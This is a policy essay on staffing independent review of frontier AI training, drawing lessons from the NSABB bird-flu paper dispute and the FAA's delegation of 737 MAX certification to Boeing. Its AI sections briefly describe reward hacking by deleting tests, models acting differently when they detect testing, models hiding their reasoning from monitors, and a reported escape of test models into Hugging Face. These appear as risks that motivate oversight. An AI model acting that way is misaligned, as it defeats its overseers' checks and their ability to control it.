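# Independent reviewers for frontier AI training when the experts work for the developers

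## What a reviewer of frontier training must know, and where such people work

A few companies, called developers, build nearly all frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A developer trains each new model over several months, tests it, and decides for itself whether to continue. Independent review would give people outside the company part of that decision, or at least a check on it. Governments already do something similar for dangerous biology, where boards of outside scientists advise on whether a risky experiment should go ahead. Reviewers are harder to find for AI. A virologist at one university can judge a virus experiment at another because virologists at both do much the same work, but few people outside the developers have ever worked on a frontier training run, the training of a new model at or near the highest capability then available. People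 with that experience tend to be current or former employees of the firms under review.

Outsiders can take three roles that are easily confused. A review panel judges whether risky work may proceed, and on what conditions. An evaluator tests the model or its safeguards. An auditor checks the developer's conduct against a written standard or a law. Halfway through a training run, for example, the evaluator measures whether the model can break into a computer network, and the auditor checks the records to see whether the developer paused when its own rules required it. The panel reads both reports and decides whether the run should continue, stop, or continue with changes. An excellent evaluator may have no useful view on whether a risk is worth taking, and a panel can decide sensibly even if no member has ever run a test, as long as it can rely on good evaluators and auditors.

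Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" to cover both outside verification of a company's safety claims and checks against standards. They rank audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor must take on the company's word. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A panel today would therefore decide largely on evidence that the developer supplied or chose to make available.

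### How a frontier training run works

A run starts with pretraining. The developer collects and filters a huge body of text and other data, splits it into tokens (roughly, fragments of words), and has a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, so that the next predictions are slightly better. By the early 2020s, the leading models were training on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

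Perplexity is a common measure of progress, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that came next at position i, its perplexity over N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i). A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The developer builds environments, each consisting of a task, the tools to attempt it, and a grader that scores the attempt. Suppose the task is to fix a bug and the grader runs a set of software tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more common. If some attempts pass because they delete the tests, deleting tests becomes more common too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the main reason a flaw in an environment matters so much, because training reinforces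 the behavior until it becomes a habit.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each is a working model, so testers can examine it long before the run is over.

Public release comes much later, so a review that waits for it can miss earlier dangers. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, a combination of OpenAI's models, one of them still in testing, got out of a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI has since changed its process. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and external release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself. A staff advisory group may look at the decisions, and a committee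 of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### What a reviewer would have to judge

A reviewer must first know the training plan, including the size of the run, the data and tasks that go into it, the capabilities the developer expects, and the points at which it will pause to examine the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and was holding back its largest planned RL run while it studied how the model behaved in smaller ones. A reviewer of that decision would need to know whether behaviour in a small run predicts behaviour in a large one, and OpenAI is itself unsure. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier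 RL run. The company hopes such documents will grow into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it concedes that matching the rigour of those industries is hard because each new level of AI capability brings unforeseen complexity.

A reviewer must also know about the training environments. OpenAI wants both software agents and human reviewers to check training tasks for flaws, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also wants to keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may stop writing down what monitors need to read. An outside reviewer would ask how many environments a person has read, how the flawed ones were found, and what the developer did about a model that had already trained on them.

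A reviewer must also be able to interpret tests run on checkpoints during training. Frontier developers publish safety policies that say when they will test for dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists testing during training as well as before and after release. But a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's September guidelines call on developers to track this and to set thresholds beyond which a run may not continue. A reviewer who reads a clean test result at a checkpoint therefore has to ask whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

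OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three groups of dangerous abilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open new ones. In August 2026 OpenAI reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical level for cybersecurity, and said that it would revise the framework. Reviewers should not expect tests alone to settle such matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began limited use of a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that none of the company's pre-release tests had caught.

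Internal safeguards should catch the rest. OpenAI said in August that its detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, it expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. That is a large share, and a reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI maintains it when a deadline is close.

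People also review the safety case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case, the training team has to answer it, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run.

Security is the last and most familiar item. The reviewer must judge whether a model could escape the computers that hold it and whether a thief could break in. OpenAI now says developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it uses its own strongest models to attack the defenses around the training system.

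### What outsiders can read, and what they learn only on the job

Outsiders can learn how pretraining and RL work from textbooks and papers, and the developers publish their safety policies and much of their thinking on monitoring. But many details of specific models are not public. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 in the Stanford HAI count, 80 were released without their training code and four had open-source code. Several of the most resource-intensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without a parameter count, dataset size or training duration. Outsiders can still estimate computing power, and a few groups, such as the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish nearly everything about much smaller runs. Outsiders can learn how to train models from these runs, but some of the worrying problems may never occur at that scale.

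The formula for perplexity, for example, is public and fits on one line, but knowing what a given drop in it will mean for the finished model takes experience of earlier training runs. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, together with other tests, as a basis for common limits on capability, and published its own models' scores over time. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch, the scores come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between developers and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

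The same goes for much of what staff learn on large runs, such as how often environments break, which odd readings come from faulty hardware, and how many alerts a healthy monitoring system produces in a week. The table sorts the main review questions by whether they need that kind of experience. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and a practitioner might sort a row or two differently.

| Review question | Can a well-read outsider answer it? | What experience of large runs adds |
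|---|---|---|
| Does the plan set stopping points, and who can call a stop? | Yes | Little |
| Will findings from smaller runs hold at full size? | No | Memory of which findings failed to carry over before |
| Do the environments reward cheating? | Partly: a good engineer can read a sample | A sense of which flaws spread through training |
| Is an odd result at a checkpoint a fault or a warning? | Rarely | Knowledge of what a normal run looks like |
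| Could the model help with a weapon or a cyberattack? | Mostly, with biologists and security specialists | Skill at drawing out a model's full ability |
| Would the monitoring catch a serious breach? | Partly | Knowledge of usual alert rates and how staff react |
| Could the model get out, or a thief get in? | Mostly | Familiarity with very large computing clusters |

A panel has little chance of answering two of the seven questions without someone who has worked on frontier training. Both are central to the decision, since a panel that cannot tell whether evidence from small runs holds for large ones has to trust the developer on the point in dispute. The other five need ordinary expertise of a high standard, with an insider available to consult.

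Freedman and Hadfield dispute that talent is the bottleneck, though they accept that most frontier safety expertise sits inside the companies. They argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of what independent review needs, but that no system requires and rewards such review. Freedman has a position to defend, because he runs Fathom, an organisation that also backs independent verification. The argument is still right about testing, security and audit, but it doesn't cover whether a small training run predicts a large one, because none of the organisations listed trains frontier models.

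### Where the experts work

According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and academia produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42. The research group Epoch AI chose the models by hand for their importance, so the list is not a census, but no plausible change to the selection would close the gap between industry and academia.

New entrants are split less unevenly than that. In the same index's 2024 counts for the United States and Canada, 288 new AI PhDs went into industry, 145 into academia and nine into government, which is a very small supply for two national governments. (These are 62.75%, 31.59% and 1.96% of the year's graduates; the rest were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. Stanford HAI also gives industry's share as 65%, which is the figure if the rest are excluded.) Industry's share has fallen from a peak of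 77% in 2022, and all the growth since then has gone to universities. This is good news for anyone who wants professors on a review panel in 2035, but it does little for a panel now, because a new PhD who goes straight into a university post has most likely never seen a frontier run from the inside.

Broad workforce counts don't show how many people have held a technical job on a frontier training run, which is the number that matters for a review panel. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked on developing AI systems as of March 2026. The estimate includes everyone who designs, trains, adapts or deploys such systems and isn't split by employer, so someone who tunes a small model for a bank counts the same as someone who runs pretraining at Google. A developer's total headcount would also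 mislead, since it includes sales staff and product engineers. The number of people who have done technical work on a frontier run must be a small fraction of either total.

Far fewer people work on safety. By a rough tally, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and perhaps 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical areas. The tally covers only organisations known for safety and misses people elsewhere, including some university researchers, so the true number is higher. Training fellowships were on course to add 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, most of them at the start of their careers.

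Pay helps explain the pattern. Stanford HAI mentions lucrative industry salaries as part of what draws new PhDs. Public bodies can compete for some specialists. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of nine inspection systems by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, uses market salary to gauge how rare an auditor's skills are. It gives $122,000 a year for a cybersecurity analyst in nuclear power, which a government can pay. But AI developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, which ministries and universities don't have.

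### What independence consists of

A reviewer's independence has at least four parts. The first is employment, meaning who can hire, promote or dismiss the reviewer. The second is money, which includes fees, grants, free computing credits and investments. The third is access, meaning who decides what the reviewer sees, when they see it, and whether they will get access again. The fourth is publication, meaning who has the final say over what the public report contains. A professor with a permanent post may be independent in employment and publication but still run all her experiments on credits from the company she is studying.

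Stein and colleagues conclude from the auditing literature that auditors tend to be lenient when the audited firm selects them, because they want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information.

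The evidence on access is more direct. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or model access behind them were at most partially independent. They saw a similar split in joint tests by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but the published record shows no sign that it ran the models. Twelve projects is a small sample, and the researchers classified the projects themselves. Still, a different result seems unlikely, since whoever controls the access can end the study.

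Present financial interests and hopes of a future job both weaken a reviewer's independence. An auditor has a present financial interest when it also sells consulting to the firms it audits, which Stein and colleagues say is common even among government-appointed auditors. Hope of a future job affects even reviewers with no money at stake. A government tester on a two-year contract may grade a developer's model in the spring and apply for a job there in the autumn. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, fixed times during which people may not move from reviewer to developer or from developer to reviewer.

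Familiarity is the tendency to go easy on people one knows. OpenAI's dissent report is a good idea, but its writer is a colleague of the team whose safety case it criticizes and may soon need that team's help. Access dependence affects outsiders who can work only if the developer keeps giving them access. An evaluator who had three weeks with the last model and wants three weeks with the next has a reason to phrase a bad finding gently, even if no one threatens them. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about researchers who rely on industry computing, describe this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize future access.

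### Why shares are an unusually strong tie

Shares combine several of these problems, and they outlast the job. Someone who left a developer three years ago and now teaches at a university may still own part of the company. Suppose this person earns $150,000 a year and holds shares worth $3 million. If they sit on a review panel whose ruling delays a training run, and the company's value drops by 5%, they lose $150,000, a year's pay, from a single ruling. A consultant on the same panel risks only the next contract, and only if the company takes offence. It is plausible that safety decisions affect company value, as OpenAI says that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position.

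Shares in a rival developer are also a financial tie, but they can bias a reviewer in either direction. Stopping one developer may raise its competitors' share prices, or it may lower the whole group's if investors conclude that the same panel will stop the others next.

The usual remedies for conflicts of interest work poorly here. Recusal, or standing aside from a decision, works when both the conflict and the decision concern only one company. There are so few developers that a condition the panel sets for one training run is likely to be expected of the rest, so a member who sits out her former employer's case still helps write its rules. Selling the shares would be cleaner, but shares in a private company have no open market, and staff can usually sell only when the company allows it. Some officials use a blind trust, in which a trustee manages the investments without the owner knowing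 what they are. This doesn't help if the owner knows that the trust holds only shares in one AI company and that the trustee cannot sell them.

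## The US biosecurity advisory board: reviewers from universities and government

University biologists seldom own a stake in the experiments they review, so conflicts over shares are mostly absent in biology, but reviewers can have other ties to the work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on dual-use research, meaning legitimate science that someone could also use to do harm. In 2011 and 2012, its members judged two flu experiments paid for by an agency that also funded many of their own laboratories.

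The idea for the board followed the anthrax letters of October 2001. Congress asked the National Academies how the country should handle biological research that could be misused. A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserve close scrutiny, including any that makes a germ more virulent, and proposed a national advisory board. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, swore in the first 23 members in June 2005, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

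### Who sits on the board

The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints up to 25 voting members to the board for terms of up to four years. The charter, reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, lists about twenty useful fields, from virology and plant health to law enforcement, scientific publishing and "public perspective". At least eight departments and offices, including Defense, Agriculture and the Director of National Intelligence, also send nonvoting officials. NIH runs the board, and an NIH employee approves every meeting and agenda, which became contentious in 2012. The board only gives advice. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, points out that it had no legal authority to block a publication or order changes.

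The table groups the voting members of four boards by main employer and lists retired members under the job they retired from. NSABB (2016) and NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) give full rosters for those years.

| Year | Voting members | Universities | Government and public hospitals | Companies and trade groups | Nonprofits and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 22 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
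| 2016 | 22 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

University members have consistently held most of the votes on the US biosecurity advisory board. The government has many non-voting members (18 in 2016) but few votes. Companies have had very little representation.

Most members are not specialists in the experiments the board worries about. The 2022 board included a philosopher, Harvard's chief research compliance officer and an executive from a trade group for drug distributors. Judging by job titles, about a third of its members had run laboratories that study disease. This mix is normal for an advisory board, and it means NIH needs only a handful of such specialists at a time.

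The board also costs little to run. Its charter puts the yearly cost at $147,127 for members' pay and travel, plus about $43,500 for a fifth of a staff member's time. Pay and travel come to less than $6,000 for each of the 25 seats. The cost is low because universities pay the members' salaries and let them spend time on public service. An AI panel of company engineers could cost as little only if the companies under review paid its members.

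### The conflict rules, step by step

Voting members serve as special government employees, which federal law defines as people who work for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. They keep their outside jobs, but much of the ethics law for full-time officials applies to them.

A new member files a financial disclosure form covering investments, outside income and positions held elsewhere. Government ethics officials compare the form with the work that will come before the committee. Advisory committee members usually file confidentially, so the public can't read the form.

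They look mainly for possible violations of section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. Officials commit a crime if they take part, personally and substantially, in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The statute also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an outside employer, and any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

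A member with such an interest can sell it, stand aside, or ask for a waiver. For advisory committees, the appointing official may grant one after reading the disclosure form and certifying in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. (The White House has used a neighbouring provision for AI officials with technology holdings.) The certification gets easier to justify as experts get scarcer. NIH can replace a virologist who has a conflicting investment with another virologist, but in a field with very few qualified people, almost every member who asked for a waiver would have a good argument that nobody else could do the job.

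A standing exemption in federal ethics rules also lets advisory committee members work on general policy that affects their outside employer only as one of many similar employers. A professor may therefore advise on safety rules for all US university laboratories. The exemption does not cover members' shares in their employer, so it would be of little use to AI company staff who are paid partly in shares.

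The last step is disclosure at the meeting. In February 2022 Jessica Tucker, the NIH official responsible for the board, reminded members to disclose personal, professional and financial conflicts and to stand aside if an issue could affect their interests or appear to. This goes further than section 208, which covers financial interests but not friendships or professional rivalries, but it relies on members to report their own conflicts. The board excludes members who stand aside when it calculates the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. Conflicts therefore can't stop the board from voting, though they can leave the decision to a small group.

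### Who needed a security clearance

The charter doesn't require members to hold a clearance, but anyone hearing classified information needed one. In March 2012, for example, security officials gave the board a classified briefing on the threat from the two flu papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) mentions the briefing but does not list who was cleared.

Reviewers needed a clearance only for the government's briefing on possible misuse. The papers were confidential but unclassified, and the first reviewers received them by courier, with instructions to destroy them afterwards. A virologist without a clearance could therefore have fully judged the biology, but would have had to take the government's word on who might misuse it. The briefing may not have been very useful. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota who sat on the board, called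 it one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The two papers described versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo had sent his to *Nature*. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, had funded both.

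NIH had wanted this work, and in 2006 a panel it gathered to set priorities for bird flu research called for experiments on how the virus might become able to spread between people. Robert Webster, a flu virologist on the panel, told *Nature* that it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". Much of the alarm came from outside the field. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), an account by a retired judge who sat on the board, describes how national security staff at the White House saw the manuscripts and took their worries to the health department, which turned to the board.

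Eight members received the papers on 12 October 2011. All 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of redaction, but he concluded from the data that the work was too easy to repeat.

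Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, later said that everyone had panned the advice, including the researchers, the people who would not get the data, and officials who couldn't work out how to implement it. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a closed meeting in Geneva, where the participants, mostly academic flu researchers, recommended full publication. NIH then asked its own board to review revised versions of the papers on 29 and 30 March.

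Members had two hours to read the new versions in silence while about 60 officials and administrators looked on. They heard from the authors and reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours. They then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

The board's findings record no recusals. Eighteen members voted on the Fouchier paper, four fewer than had taken part in the autumn, and the findings give no reason for the drop. Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, did not vote, but Ehrlich lists him among the agency members of the board, which debated the papers his institute had paid for.

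The votes changed for several reasons, only some of them scientific. The revised papers made it clearer that Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Yong (2012) reported in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* that Keim suspected the board would have voted against the papers again if they had come back unchanged. The board also saw unpublished evidence on the public health benefits, and on the first day of the meeting the government released a new policy for screening such research earlier.

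But the members had also lost the option of redaction. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told them that export-control and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system for selective sharing quickly, so members who still preferred redaction had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the members had found they "couldn't make redaction work". The 12 to 6 vote is therefore a poor measure of how many members thought the paper safe.

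The members had all read the same manuscript and questioned the same author, but they also disagreed on a technical question. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, and that nobody could quickly misuse the paper as written. The minority thought the virus appeared to be as dangerous as its wild parent and that the paper would directly help someone make it.

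### Osterholm's complaint and the reply

Osterholm was one of the six. On 12 April he sent a letter, later leaked, to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who oversaw the board. He argued that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", but he did not allege a sinister motive.

His main objection was to the choice of experts. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he complained that the people who told the board how hard it would be to repeat the experiments did the same kind of research, so its decision would affect them. Senior flu researchers outside that line of work could have spoken, and he had tried to get them heard. One had written to him that only a handful of laboratories could do the ferret experiment, but that many, including the researcher's own, could rebuild the virus within weeks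 once the mutations were public. *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (Pandemic Information News, 2012) includes long extracts from Osterholm's letter. He also noted that nobody from the international bodies that track the disease in animals had spoken, although the authors claimed that their data would help with that tracking.

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported Patterson's point-by-point reply of 25 April. She denied that the agenda was meant to produce any result beyond a rigorous discussion. She said NIH had sent members a draft on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm. She also said that an official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior figure from the World Health Organization had covered surveillance. As for disinterested experts, she said the board's own members were experts whom the government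 had chosen for their impartial advice.

She also wrote that NIH had received no suggestions from Osterholm about whom to invite. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Osterholm's letter said he had recommended several people, which is hard to reconcile with her account. Either Patterson or Osterholm was mistaken, or his suggestions didn't reach NIH. (CIDRAP News belongs to Osterholm's own research centre, though it gave Patterson's side at length.) Two other members, Ehrlich and the microbiologist David Relman, thought the letter raised legitimate points. Both had also voted against Fouchier's paper, so their support is only mild corroboration.

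Patterson's point about the members' own expertise is fair, since the board did have virologists. But the members had just split two to one on whether the paper was dangerous, which is when a panel most needs advice from someone with no stake in the outcome. NIH had chosen the speakers and had also paid for the research. Osterholm's complaint is valid on that point, even if he never submitted any names.

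Another worry was that members might hesitate to offend the agency that funded so many of them. Asked about that risk, Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who voted to publish both papers, told *Nature*, "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," but added that he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea that his institute would take revenge "preposterous". He was probably right, but Imperiale had still considered the risk. Section 208 would be little help here. Members' grants were unlikely to rise or fall predictably with the fate of a paper from Rotterdam, so they had no obvious financial interest in the vote. NIH funding also did not determine how members voted, since Osterholm ran an NIH-supported flu centre and voted no.

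Ehrlich wanted to separate the reviewers from the funder by creating a presidential commission with its own staff, budget and agenda, where an agency could take only a limited part in discussing research it had funded. The government took a smaller step that kept the reviewers in the same department as the funder. Epstein, who represented the White House science office on the board in 2016, explains that from 2013 the health department reviewed the riskiest flu proposals above the level of the funding agency, to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest.

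### Were there enough outsiders?

NIH could fill the board because many laboratories do related work on public grants and publish their methods, so no employer could keep the relevant knowledge to itself. A scientist in Michigan can learn what a scientist in Rotterdam did by reading the paper, and often has the equipment to try it. The board noted that both H5N1 studies had used well-known techniques.

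Some evidence supports the objection that only a small circle of colleagues really understood these experiments. When the two lead authors, Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of research in January 2012, 37 colleagues signed with them. Both men had been shocked to learn that they had independently found some of the same mutations. At a meeting in Geneva, a group made up mostly of flu researchers backed full publication, and the panel that asked for the research had overlooked the risk of misuse.

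This matters more for some questions than for others. The board had trouble interpreting the ferret results, which required specialists close to the work. Fouchier said that members had misunderstood how lethal his virus was because the original paper was not explicit enough. They could clear this up only by asking him. Relman was still unconvinced after hearing his answer, and the board had no disinterested ferret specialist to turn to.

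Any virologist who routinely makes flu mutants could have given a useful opinion on whether another laboratory could rebuild the virus from the published paper, and Osterholm's correspondent did. Animal health officials could have judged the claims about surveillance. Weighing the risks against the benefits required the mix of scientists, lawyers and public health people that the board already had.

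The objection is therefore right about the ferret work but weak elsewhere. The evidence that outsiders were available is limited, since it rests largely on Osterholm's account and one unnamed virologist, although he said that many flu researchers around the world agreed. Still, if many laboratories can rebuild a virus, many people must be able to say whether it is easy, and the board did without them because nobody invited them.

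Virology has outsiders who can judge an experiment because the field publishes its methods. In this case, the board had proposed withholding them. If redaction had become routine, later boards would have had fewer of these outsiders to consult and more reason to rely on the researchers who ran the experiments.

### From 22 voting members to five

The board did not meet between November 2012 and October 2014. About two years after the votes, eleven of its original members learned that the government no longer needed them, according to a *Science* report relayed by the blog Avian Flu Diary. By May 2016 Keim, Osterholm, Relman, Casadevall, Imperiale and Ehrlich had all gone. Revenge is a poor explanation, because the departures included people from both sides of the Fouchier vote, and many had served far longer than four years. But the episode showed how easily the government could replace half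 of a board that was supposed to give it independent advice.

The board later helped shape policy on research that could make viruses more dangerous, with reports in 2016 and 2023. It last met in November 2024. It is currently assigned to advise on AI models and other software that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including how to test such models. The health department made Rachel Levinson of Arizona State University chair in January 2025, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025).

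In September 2026 NIH's page still showed the charter filed in April 2024, which expires after two years unless the government renews it. The page listed five voting members, all from the 2022 board. One of them, the biosafety manager Shannon Benjamin, had since moved from Boston University to Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Judging by their job titles, none of the five works mainly on AI.

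The board has five voting members, eleven non-voting officials and twenty vacant voting seats. The United States still has enough microbiologists for the Secretary to fill those seats from the same universities as before. Three voting members make a quorum, so if two of the five recused themselves over a conflict of interest, the other three could still meet, and two of them could decide a vote.

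## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification by the manufacturer's own engineers

As in frontier AI, the people who know a new Boeing airliner best work for the company that makes it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, therefore cannot staff its reviews from universities as the biosecurity board does. Instead, it lets some of the manufacturer's employees act on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, it left the safety documents for flight software to those employees, and that software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

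### How delegation works

US law has allowed aviation officials to delegate some of their work since the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which an outside panel completed in 2024. Since a rule change in 2005, a whole company has been able to apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and Boeing has held one since 2009. The company must show that it has enough experienced staff and must protect the employees who do the FAA's work from interference. These employees, called unit members, inspect aircraft, witness tests, approve designs and issue certificates. While doing this work, they legally represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing.

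Boeing pays the members of its ODA unit and selects them, although the FAA has had to approve each new member since 2022. Their company supervisors have authority over their pay and careers. Until 2021, Boeing did not separate the management of its ODA from the design engineers and business units whose work the members judged.

In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post that defends delegation, compares about 400 certification engineers at the FAA with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. Most Boeing engineers have nothing to do with certification, so a fairer comparison is between the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA in 2019 and the 45 in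 the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they also had to review whatever work the FAA had kept for itself. Each Boeing airliner programme had two FAA technical staff, some of them new to the job.

### What the FAA's engineers did not know

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an update of an airliner that dated from 1967. Its new engines differed in size and position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle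 between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a wrong reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team made up largely of foreign regulators, reconstructed the approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA initially let Boeing's ODA accept about 40% of the project's certification plans. It delegated more as the work went on, including the MCAS safety documents, which FAA engineers had first kept for themselves.

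Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. It scattered the description of the software across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, but important assumptions behind it stayed in the company's internal files, and the summary arrived too late to influence the design. The draft manual for pilots also stopped mentioning MCAS, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs did not fully understand it.

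Some FAA staff may have heard about MCAS in briefings, but the review team could not see what those briefings contained. Other investigators disagreed about how much of this was deliberate. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Democratic staff wrote that report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the committee's Republicans calling it "partisan". According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the limitations of that process led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. In both accounts, the FAA approved a system it did not understand.

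The review team believed that the FAA would probably have pushed Boeing into a safer design if it had been involved in certifying MCAS. This is plausible but hard to prove. The FAA had very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines, and some of its engineers knew little about key parts of the MAX. The team suggested that they knew little partly because of their lack of involvement. If so, delegation had weakened the FAA's ability to check the work it delegated.

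### Pressure on the designated engineers

The review team also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who approved work for the FAA, and attributed the pressure to conflicting priorities and a poor working environment. The FAA already knew about the problem. Its Boeing office had interviewed unit members and required the company to take corrective action.

Boeing's procedures also made it awkward to ask the FAA for help. An engineer with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the ODA first. Engineers could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method for showing that a design met the rules, and they then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. Under these rules, an engineer who thought a manager was rushing an approval would have had good reason not to call the FAA.

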